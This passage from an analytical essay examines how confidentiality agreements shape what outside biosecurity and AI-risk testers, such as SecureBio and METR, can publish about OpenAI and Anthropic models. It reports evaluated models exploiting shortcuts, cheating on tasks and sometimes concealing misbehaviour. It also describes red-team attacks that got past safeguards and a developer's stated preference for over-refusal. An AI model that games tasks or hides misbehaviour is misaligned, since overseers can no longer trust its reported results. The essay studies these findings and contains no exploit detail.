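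Nothing in the excerpts forbids criticism as such. If Hale buys a subscription and finds that the product still gives dangerous answers, OpenAI's reply to the Future of Life Institute suggests that she can publish this without asking permission. But the supplier contract forbids her to use confidential information for anything except the job, and the question that produced the dangerous answer in July might count as her work product. She may use it again if she can prove she wrote it before she signed. Otherwise, it would be safer for another virologist who has never seen the checkpoint or discussed it with Hale to test the product with new questions.

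If OpenAI releases the tested checkpoint itself, the dangerous answer no longer comes from a non-public model. But it is still Hale's work product, which the supplier contract treats as confidential, and she still needs approval to publish it. Hale's lawyer could reply that OpenAI had no reason to tie the definition of non-public models to the publication date if everything was going to stay secret after release. That is a decent argument, but the excerpts don't show whether it is correct.

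The researcher contract permits more. Hale could publish the answer in an academic paper, leaving out anything hazardous, and then discuss the paper with the reporter. She would have to publish first, because a phone call is not an academic publication. Even then OpenAI might object, because its contract distinguishes between released and unreleased versions, but its survey reply distinguishes between tests run before and after release, and Hale ran hers before. If she is free to use the product, she could avoid the dispute by asking it the same question again. But the company may have added a filter that blocks the answer, even though the underlying model is the same one she tested.

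Under the researcher contract, by August 2028 Hale can describe the dangerous answer and name the model, unless OpenAI can show that a trade secret is involved. The two-year period runs separately for each piece of information, so what the company told her about the repair in September 2026 stays confidential until September 2028. No published clause of the supplier contract ends the duty of confidentiality, which may last for the rest of her life.

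Outside testers examined GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol a year later. A warning delayed by two years will therefore usually concern a model that few people still use, and it will come too late to protect anyone who relied on that model in the meantime.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It wants to allow work that improves the understanding of safety without disclosing its intellectual property.

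The point about accuracy has some merit, because test results depend on details that are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had sometimes exploited shortcuts instead of doing the work. Without those successes the estimate fell to about six hours, so publishing the first number would have badly misled readers.

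A biologist could make a similar mistake, for instance by blaming a model's safeguards for an answer that came from a version without any. The developer would be well placed to notice, and it could correct the error by seeing the draft and commenting on it, and perhaps by publishing a reply, without having the power to stop publication.

The same document contains a good argument for letting testers name the model. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to specify the model, its settings, the tools it could use and the safeguards in place, so that readers can interpret the results. An account of an unnamed chatbot usually lacks all of these details. However, OpenAI makes the recommendation "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and its contracts give it considerable control over what counts as confidential. A tester who follows this advice could therefore still need OpenAI's permission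 to publish the most useful parts of the report.

Protecting intellectual property is a good reason to keep secret how a filter works. It is a much less convincing reason to require Hale to get permission before saying that a product on sale has a weak safeguard, if her opinion reveals nothing about how the safeguard works.

### What other developers have published

Other developers have mostly described their terms by answering the Future of Life Institute's surveys. In 2026 the institute gave companies a list of publication arrangements and asked them to select all that applied, and OpenAI selected five. One was that findings remain internal, which OpenAI said some evaluators prefer, including government institutes in some cases. No company committed in its published answer to reproducing an independent report in the model card without redactions.

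Anthropic answered that evaluators may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and that it also summarises their findings itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the same terms in a comparison published the previous November. Anthropic added no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it may refuse permission altogether, or whether its right of review ends once the model is on sale. OpenAI's wording matters most to a tester on these two points.

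Google DeepMind reported only that it publishes its own high-level summaries and has the final say over them. It did not select any of the options under which testers could publish, though this doesn't prove that it forbids them to. As of the 2025 comparison, Google had not named its outside testers, but in 2026 it named three of them: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

Google DeepMind also told the Future of Life Institute that it does not log what outside testers ask or what the model answers, although testers share some of this material by agreement. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement on request when technically feasible. This is meant to protect the testers' methods, which is reasonable because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass the tests. But it also means that the only record of an alarming answer may be in the notes of a tester who can't show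 them to anyone outside the company.

Meta named four organisations that had worked on biological risks, including SecureBio and Deloitte, but the published survey has no answer from Meta on whether those organisations may publish their findings. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators could publish after review or redaction, but it did not name the evaluators, so readers would not know whose reports to look for. xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey.

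The most generous terms came from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which said in 2025 that evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was released. In 2026 it reported that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model before release, so there were no results for the permission to cover.

Developers seem to keep control over disclosure even when they give outsiders unusually deep access. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published.

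Microsoft was not among the nine companies in the 2026 survey and does not appear to have published its terms. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' current practices and does not set binding rules. The Forum wants assessors to follow confidentiality agreements and receive only the minimum information necessary. It also considers independent judgment a mark of a good assessment, but lists protocols for sharing findings as a subject for further work.

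According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to use outside evaluators who follow strict confidentiality protocols. The companies must give those evaluators enough access, information and time to do their work.

A biologist who gets an offer from any of these developers except OpenAI can therefore learn little about the confidentiality terms before seeing the contract, and colleagues who have already signed one may not be allowed to describe it.

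## Expert findings that reach the public through the developer

A biologist who has signed terms like OpenAI's is usually authorised to tell the public what happened in a test only through the developer's system card. The developer writes the card and decides which of the outsiders' findings to include.

### The panel for ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, can browse the web and operate software on a user's behalf. OpenAI's system card for the product, *ChatGPT agent*, describes a panel of seven experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity. Each spent three to five hours trying potentially dangerous tasks on a helpful-only version. Some tasks called for knowledge, such as retrieving a laboratory protocol or working out why an experiment had failed. Others required the model to take actions, such as downloading a genome or running biological design software.

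The experts then rated how well the model had done, how much it could help people with different levels of training, and how it compared with other resources they knew. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated its success about 7.7 on average. OpenAI reported that the model handled the knowledge tasks about as well as a specialist and was weaker when it had to act, perhaps because of technical glitches and incomplete answers.

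The 7.7 is a score for completing tasks, not a measure of danger. The experts also scored uplift, but OpenAI printed no figure for it and instead summarised their views in a paragraph. They thought the model could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience, by cutting days of research to minutes. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could make a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. They saw the real threat as a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

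That is useful, and it fits the other evidence that people with some training gain the most. But readers can't tell how many of the seven held each view. Even the average is hard to interpret, because different sets of scores could produce it. If each expert gave one overall score, 7.7 could come from five 8s and two 7s, or from five 9s, a 5 and a 4. In the second case, two of the seven would have found the model much less capable than their colleagues did.

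OpenAI convened a similar panel for GPT-5 and says that it shared the exercise in the system cards for both launches. According to OpenAI, the experts gave detailed feedback on where a model provided real help with a particular step and where it offered only a less helpful summary. Almost none of that detail appears in the ChatGPT Agent system card. Publishing some of it would have been hazardous, but publishing the number of experts who thought a novice could succeed would not have been.

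The same document is much more precise about people without relevant expertise. OpenAI had them take hour-long quizzes about two biological agents, one quiz with search engines alone and one with ChatGPT Agent available. They averaged 50.5% on one topic and 36.9% on the other with ChatGPT Agent, against 44.7% and 37.8% without it. OpenAI gave the size of every group, from 33 to 48 people, and a margin of error for each score. It also said it had designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations, so readers can tell that the quizzes could have missed a moderate benefit. But the participants used the version with safeguards and had only an hour for each quiz. The panel was worried about persistent novices, and readers have only the summary paragraph about them.

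### Disagreements and repairs

OpenAI publishes some criticism. It reported that eight people from SecureBio tried the helpful-only version and thought its skill at finding and combining sources gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, looked at novel weapons and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. FAR.AI tested the safeguards and thought they were stronger than those of comparable models, but warned that they depended heavily on one layer of monitoring.

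OpenAI also disclosed a problem with SecureBio's test. Partway through, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single short period of reasoning. Its scores on the questions being tested at the time fell below those of an older model. Without that detail, readers might have concluded that the newer model was worse at biology.

Anyone who doubts a summary can ask these organisations about it because they are named, and SecureBio also publishes its own reports. OpenAI did not attribute any of the panel's opinions to a particular expert, so readers do not know which expert to ask about them.

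The system card gives the least detail about what happened after an expert reported a concern. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get harmful answers from a version of the model with early safeguards. They sent OpenAI 110 submissions they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI stated that before launch it had either patched each of those 16 or decided after manual review that the content was allowed.

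So at least 94 of the submissions that a specialist had considered unsafe fell below the company's thresholds. This may be reasonable, since the testers wanted high scores and so had an incentive to submit doubtful cases, and another expert helped with the scoring. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 16 it patched and how many it decided to allow, or whether the people who had submitted them agreed. The number patched matters because OpenAI's reviewers and its scoring system hardly disagreed about what counts as dangerous if it patched 15, but disagreed most of the time if it patched two.

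Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its policy may "sometimes conflict with expert assessments", especially on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It considered the remaining risk small because it would rather refuse too much than too little. It gave no example of such a conflict. The card is a public summary of an internal report on the safeguards, and the full report may well contain more.

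The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks on the safeguards that worked across many questions. OpenAI said it patched all seven and promised the institute access to the updated system for further testing, but did not say whether the institute thought the patches were adequate. In David Relman's case, the public knows that the tester thought the repair was too weak but has no product to try, whereas it can try OpenAI's. A system card in this style could have reported the repair to Relman's chatbot and left out his opinion of it.

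### From Gryphon Scientific to a reporting standard

Developers published even less in 2023. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that Gryphon, his biosecurity consultancy, had been working with the developers of leading language models since February. The work included red teaming and controlled experiments. One client was Anthropic, which announced its testing for national security risks in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) but did not release Gryphon's detailed findings. Anthropic evidently treated biology differently, since it had earlier published both the methods and results of red teaming by crowdworkers. Gryphon also helped OpenAI write test questions, which the company was still using for ChatGPT Agent two years later.

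System cards have since become much longer, but developers still differ in what they include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Most of them work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a bad test.

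STREAM asks the developer to explain which threat a test is relevant to and what result would establish or rule out a dangerous ability. The report should include a sample question and answer, the number of questions and the scoring method. It should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards in place and the methods used to get the best performance out of it. Scores need a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance, or a reason for omitting that comparison. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe them and report how often they agreed.

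In the last part of the checklist, on conclusions, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what evidence would have proved them wrong, how long they had to interpret the results before launch, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. Only the last of these could help a dissenting biologist. Under STREAM, OpenAI would have had to mention a serious split among its seven experts, though it would still have decided what counted as serious.

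McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard for benchmarks and added preliminary guidance on uplift trials, so the main checklist does not cover a panel of specialists trying out their own scenarios. The standard's question about disagreements applies to a developer's overall conclusions, so it could still cover a panel whose views influenced those conclusions.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave hazardous detail out of the public report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that third party. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the industry guidance from Frontier Model Forum, lists the research question and the general field of biology as suitable for publication, while more sensitive information goes only to trusted experts or stays private. Material reaches a wider audience only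 when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. This is sensible for protocols and test questions, but someone has to decide which tier material belongs in, and a reader who sees only the public tier can't tell whether a passage was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. A statement from an outsider who had read the passage would tell them which.

### How actual system cards compare

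McCaslin and colleagues included a guide for scoring system cards, illustrated with an invented example. By their criteria, OpenAI's reporting of ChatGPT Agent's benchmark results is mixed. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI gave the number of questions (108), explained how it had made them harder than the published originals, and compared the model with 19 scientists with doctorates. It also explained why an older model's score had dropped since the previous system card. For its long-form questions about making a weapon, OpenAI did not give the number of questions. Another AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI said it had checked the grading against a biosecurity expert but did not report how often the two agreed.

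Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain more about what individual experts thought, such as one tester's doubts about how helpful the model was. The card for Claude Mythos 5 also acknowledges that the tested version might differ from the final one, which is the kind of detail STREAM asks for. Readers know that the median uplift score for Mythos 5.1 was 2 and that no expert gave it the top score of 4, but nearly half of the experts could still have given it a 3.

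Differences between the experts' views matter because so much depends on a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. But it found that the decision depended "inordinately" on subjective judgements by a small number of experts. It also suggested that one automated test might not have drawn out the model's full ability. Outsiders could make these criticisms only because Anthropic had published enough evidence, and they could not interview the experts or find out whether any of them would have decided differently.

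### Five cases that Anthropic disclosed

A panel can show what a model is able to do, but only the company that runs the model can see what its customers ask for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes the five cases of worrying biological research mentioned earlier, all involving people using Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic believed that no private company had published this kind of evidence about its own platform before.

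| Research | Claude model named | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | None | A filter blocked the funding application, but Claude later helped edit other documents from the project |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Filters kept the researcher on weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
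| Venom molecules, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | None | The filter largely let the work proceed |
| Redesigning toxins | None | The filter largely let the work proceed |

Anthropic disclosed unflattering details that a company interested only in good publicity would have left out. It explained that it had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, not to catch the work on venoms and toxins. The operator of the platform linked to the chikungunya research returned within days of a ban. Claude had also written much of the code that let the platform send biology questions to more permissive models.

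Anthropic said that it was withholding the institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, but it named the virus or group of viruses in three cases. It left the bacterial toxin in the fifth unidentified. Its reason for leaving out the names was humane. It said that these were working scientists whom it was not accusing of intending harm, and that identifying them could expose them to harm. Anthropic decided what the public would learn, and no NDA was involved.

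Anthropic disclosed more in other parts of the same report, where it placed weapons developers in China, Russia and Yemen and named Alibaba and Moonshot as companies that had used Claude's answers to train their own models. The biology cases may need more care because naming both the country and the virus could narrow the possibilities to a handful of laboratories. Anthropic shared its findings with "affected AI labs" and government authorities, so the maker of the unnamed rival model in the chikungunya case probably knows about it.

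The missing names make it hard to judge how alarming the cases are. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To find out, he would look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, which readers cannot look up without names. He also pointed out that the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the researchers might just have wanted the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

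Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* went further than Anthropic had, describing the cases as uses of the company's models "to develop biological weapons". The same article quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who called it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

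An independent reviewer could help here, much like STREAM's third party. With access to the names, the reviewer could check them against the evidence Koblentz wants and publish a judgement without identifying anyone. The reviewer could also look at the cases Anthropic left out. In a sweep of 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for misuse but, as Gounder noted, did not say how many. The selection matters because Anthropic concluded from its examples that companies should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. That may be right, but it is hard to test against five cases the company picked itself.

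Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. "The bad news is that those efforts were voluntary," he wrote in a comment that Gounder quoted. He considered it worse that no US policy required anyone to assess AI models for national security risks from biology. Gounder added that no US law had required Anthropic to build its filter or issue the report.

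Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Inglesby. In the report, Anthropic called disclosing malicious misuse a responsibility and said it hoped its examples would start a conversation with governments and the rest of the industry. That explains why Anthropic published, but gives the public no assurance that it will do so again, or that its competitors will. Competitors that find similar cases have a reason to keep quiet, since Anthropic's disclosure led Engadget to put Claude in its headline.

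## Independent reports by SecureBio and METR

The public knows about Anthropic's five misuse cases because the company chose to publish them, and about the ChatGPT Agent panel's views because OpenAI summarised them. Some outside testers also publish their own reports on models they tested before release, including SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, and METR, which mostly studies whether people could lose control of AI systems. Both groups name the model and its developer, describe the version they had, and leave out hazardous or commercially sensitive details.

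### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The filter that normally blocks dangerous biology questions was off, but the checkpoints could still refuse requests because of their training. SecureBio told readers that it had therefore tested something between the product customers use and a helpful-only model.

The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. It was the first OpenAI model to beat every human expert who had taken the test, though the experts often answered only some of the questions. On a test of biology that only a handful of specialists know, the checkpoint scored 53.2%. Three older OpenAI models had done better on the questions they agreed to answer.

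Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. OpenAI's panel for ChatGPT Agent had spent a similar amount of time, 21 to 35 hours in total, but the public received only an average score and a paragraph of opinions. SecureBio described what its scientists had tried to find out, where the model did well and where it failed.

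They found that the model usually steered dangerous questions towards general discussion and withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought that this probably limited the help a novice could get, but that an experienced person might still benefit from the model's high-level advice. Some refusals contained part of the answer, and the scientists could sometimes weaken them. In one conversation the model drew a false conclusion from a published paper and kept defending it until the scientist pointed out the error.

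SecureBio also reported the limits of its test. Two of the three scientists met so many refusals in their own fields that they couldn't establish how much the model knew. Nobody systematically tried to break the safeguards. The checkpoint refused fewer harmful questions than GPT-5.4 had, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this, because GPT-5.4's score included the effect of a filter that the checkpoint lacked. A newspaper with only the two scores could easily have reported that OpenAI's safeguards were getting worse.

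### What the GPT-5.6 Sol test found

SecureBio also had a helpful-only version of OpenAI's next flagship model, so its scientists no longer had to work around refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a summary of a longer technical document, gives results for that version and for the checkpoint OpenAI had identified as representative of the launch version. The filter was again off during this testing.

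On three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every model SecureBio had tested before. It scored 68% on the test of rare specialist knowledge, which SecureBio said was about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, but the April checkpoint had scored 53.2%. SecureBio didn't explain the difference in its summary. A later version of GPT-5.5 or different settings could account for it, and either would be a reason to treat a pre-release score as provisional.

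The model version mattered even more in a test of whether a model could design DNA sequences that get past DNA sellers' checks. The helpful-only model set a new record, using a known approach that SecureBio thought would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The launch candidate refused the task. SecureBio published both results, which readers need to judge the product.

The scientists who put questions to the helpful-only model found that it could give experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. SecureBio also reported that, without the filter, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

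The least favourable result came from SecureBio's test of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. After the release, SecureBio gave the model a mixture of harmless and high-risk biology questions. It answered 99% of the harmless ones but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, which SecureBio thinks a capable model should refuse. The best models refuse over 90%. However, an answer that isn't a refusal may still be wrong or too vague to use.

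David Relman described one frightening answer but couldn't name the model that gave it. SecureBio's account, which names the model but doesn't describe any single answer in detail, is less dramatic but more useful for most purposes. A university can compare the 66% with the figures for other products, and a journalist can ask OpenAI about it, without either of them needing to see a dangerous question.

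The figure could also point a malicious person towards GPT-5.6 Sol. But when SecureBio ran the test, the model was available only to trusted organisations, so OpenAI had a chance to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release. Readers can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI strengthened them, because it includes no response from the company.

### The rules SecureBio works by

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members drew up AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio explains how it applies AEF-1 and adds some rules of its own. Other members may apply the standard differently.

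Under these rules, SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. It shows each report to the developer before publication, and the developer can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact. Developers can't use redaction to hide how a model performed or to remove unwelcome results. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

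This last promise would have helped readers of the invented virologist Ruth Hale's story somewhat, since they couldn't interpret its blanks. SecureBio allows itself to withhold hazardous information or protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by checking a list of topics it thinks models should refuse to discuss, by consulting academics, civil society and governments, or both. Readers find out whether the gaps matter, though SecureBio doesn't promise to give the reason for each one.

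SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others, and it promises to disclose in every public report whether the company paid. It never accepts payment that depends on the result, and it doesn't let AI developers control its work.

SecureBio also protects its tests from the companies. It keeps some questions secret, withholds the answers to others, forbids developers to train on any of them, and reports overall scores so that a developer can't tune a model to particular tasks. These precautions also prevent outsiders from checking the questions, but a benchmark would reveal very little about a model's abilities if the company had trained the model on it.

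SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings aren't presented out of context. This practice would have helped the ChatGPT Agent panel, whose members had no publication of their own where they could correct OpenAI's summary. However, SecureBio does this only for results "where public disclosure is appropriate". If it tests a model and publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether the findings were too hazardous to release, uninteresting or unwelcome to the developer.

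### Do SecureBio's reports follow its rules?

SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report gives the access dates, the state of the filter, the settings and the scores, and it includes findings unfavorable to OpenAI. But it has no statement about funding, so readers don't know whether OpenAI paid for the work. SecureBio published its principles after the report, which may explain the omission, but it could still add a sentence about funding.

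The GPT-5.5 report has no statement about redactions either. Some gaps are visible because SecureBio quoted one of the model's answers with hazardous details replaced by descriptions in square brackets, which are easy to understand and don't affect the argument. But the rules require a statement only when SecureBio has redacted something, so a report without one could mean that OpenAI asked for no cuts or that SecureBio forgot to mention them. Every report should preferably include a statement.

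The post on GPT-5.6 Sol also lacks both statements, and it omits the access dates. However, it is only a summary, and these details would normally go in the full technical report.

Under SecureBio's rules, the developer can only identify business secrets, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's power to approve publications about tests run before a model's release. SecureBio may have negotiated a narrower contract than the ones OpenAI excerpted, or it may have signed similar terms and trusted OpenAI to use its power sparingly. Neither organisation appears to have published the contract.

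If SecureBio signed similar terms, a rule against redacting bad results wouldn't help much, because the developer could refuse to approve the report at all. SecureBio could decline to work for that company again, but it might still be unable to tell anyone what it had found. The safeguard test of GPT-5.6 Sol raises a further difficulty because, although SecureBio ran it after the launch, a release to trusted organisations probably doesn't make a model public under terms like OpenAI's.

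SecureBio still published the 66% score. This is decent evidence that OpenAI tolerates criticism from established testers, at least when the criticism is a score and comes with praise for the company's decision to allow the test.

### How OpenAI reviewed METR's reports

METR has explained much more about how OpenAI's review works. Its evaluations cover abilities that might let an AI system act beyond human control, not biology, but it works under the same kind of NDA. In November 2025, METR opened its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for writing software, with a "note on independence" disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text.

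According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and wouldn't judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic. It thought it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for trade secrets.

But METR also warned that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

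METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The new model's time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's report estimated a cautious upper limit of 20 hours for OpenAI's models over the next six months. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information relevant to the assumptions behind this limit, and METR told readers that it still believed the limit was justified. Readers could not check this against the confidential information, and OpenAI could apparently have stopped METR from saying it.

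The review evidently left in some awkward details. METR disclosed that OpenAI had warned it on 12 November, eight days into the work, that a bug might have affected the supposedly final checkpoint. METR collected most of its results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI would probably have cut that passage if it had used its approval power to protect its image.

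METR's report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar review three months earlier. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about the redactions, METR's Lucas Sato said that METR had removed some wording and details from a checklist of assurances it had asked OpenAI for, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent the company. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

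The list is reassuring, and it revealed no secrets. It would have been better in the report itself, where every reader could see it.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that SecureBio examined, and repeated its warning about OpenAI's legal rights almost word for word. METR again reported unflattering findings. It caught the model cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures robust. It also reported that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour.

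In at least two reports on this model, OpenAI let outsiders publish criticism that it had a commercial reason to dislike. These cases can't show how often OpenAI refuses permission to publish, because any report it blocked would be missing from the count. METR's warning is worth taking seriously for the same reason. An informal understanding lasts only as long as both sides want it to, and it may be least reliable when a finding is bad enough to delay a launch.

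### METR's changing terms with Anthropic

METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied a great deal, even within a few months. The table sets them beside the OpenAI reports.

| METR's report | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Review and approve the text | METR's conclusions and tone stayed the same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the text | METR's conclusions and tone stayed the same |
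| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off on the final text |
| Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, only minor changes |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR (2026) wrote a first draft of text for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, which Anthropic could edit before including it. METR disclosed this when it republished the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire October review. They expected future work to have different terms.

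Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can look at that material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio as one of the evaluators it was working with.

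The November assessment was the first big test of this idea. METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

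According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, much as AEF-1 requires of SecureBio. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

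These terms are clearly better than a veto, yet more was withheld from readers under them than in October, probably because METR had seen more. The October review relied on a single internal report, while in November METR had interviews and extensive company data to draw on. An evaluator with deeper access has more to report, which gives the developer more to remove.

The redactions were a serious loss because much of the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

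Still, the arrangement let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but said the models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR said OpenAI could have blocked this kind of conclusion if it depended on non-public information.

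### Who else may see the evidence?

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report, including what the company had removed. In a reply of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused because the material was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

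Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not justify withholding them from a parliamentary committee. That seems right in principle, because Anthropic had objected to information reaching other AI developers, and a committee that kept the report confidential wouldn't be giving it to them. The company could reasonably ask how the committee would store the report and who would read it.

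In September, Ajeya Cotra (2026) had argued more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make claims an auditor could simply verify or refute, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is so immature. If outsiders see only an evaluator's judgement, Cotra wrote, they can't work out what a good standard would look like.

Biology is in a somewhat better position, since SecureBio can compare a model's score with those of human experts and publish the result. But decisions about biological risk also depend heavily on what a few specialists think, as the outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 complained. Cotra's argument fully applies to those specialists' judgements. The raw evidence would often be too dangerous to publish, but a vetted laboratory or government institute could still check the judgements. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's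 report would rarely apply, because a transcript about a pathogen doesn't help a competitor train a better model.

### Why organisations get better terms

One reason for developers to allow some criticism from METR and SecureBio is that a well-known tester can make their safety claims more credible. The Frontier Model Forum lists building confidence in companies' safety claims among the uses of outside assessments. A tester's name adds that confidence only if people believe the tester is free to criticise. A biologist on an anonymous panel lends the company no such credibility, so the company has less to lose by keeping that biologist quiet.

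An organisation can also reduce the risk that a developer's secrets will leak. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, checks the backgrounds of new staff, and trains them with mock questioning by someone trying to extract secrets. It warns them that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something, because listeners can work out the answer by elimination. Outside security experts review its systems, and staff keep a log of slips and near misses. A professor working at home in the evening, as Relman was, can't match these precautions, so a developer might reasonably worry more about what such a tester would let slip.

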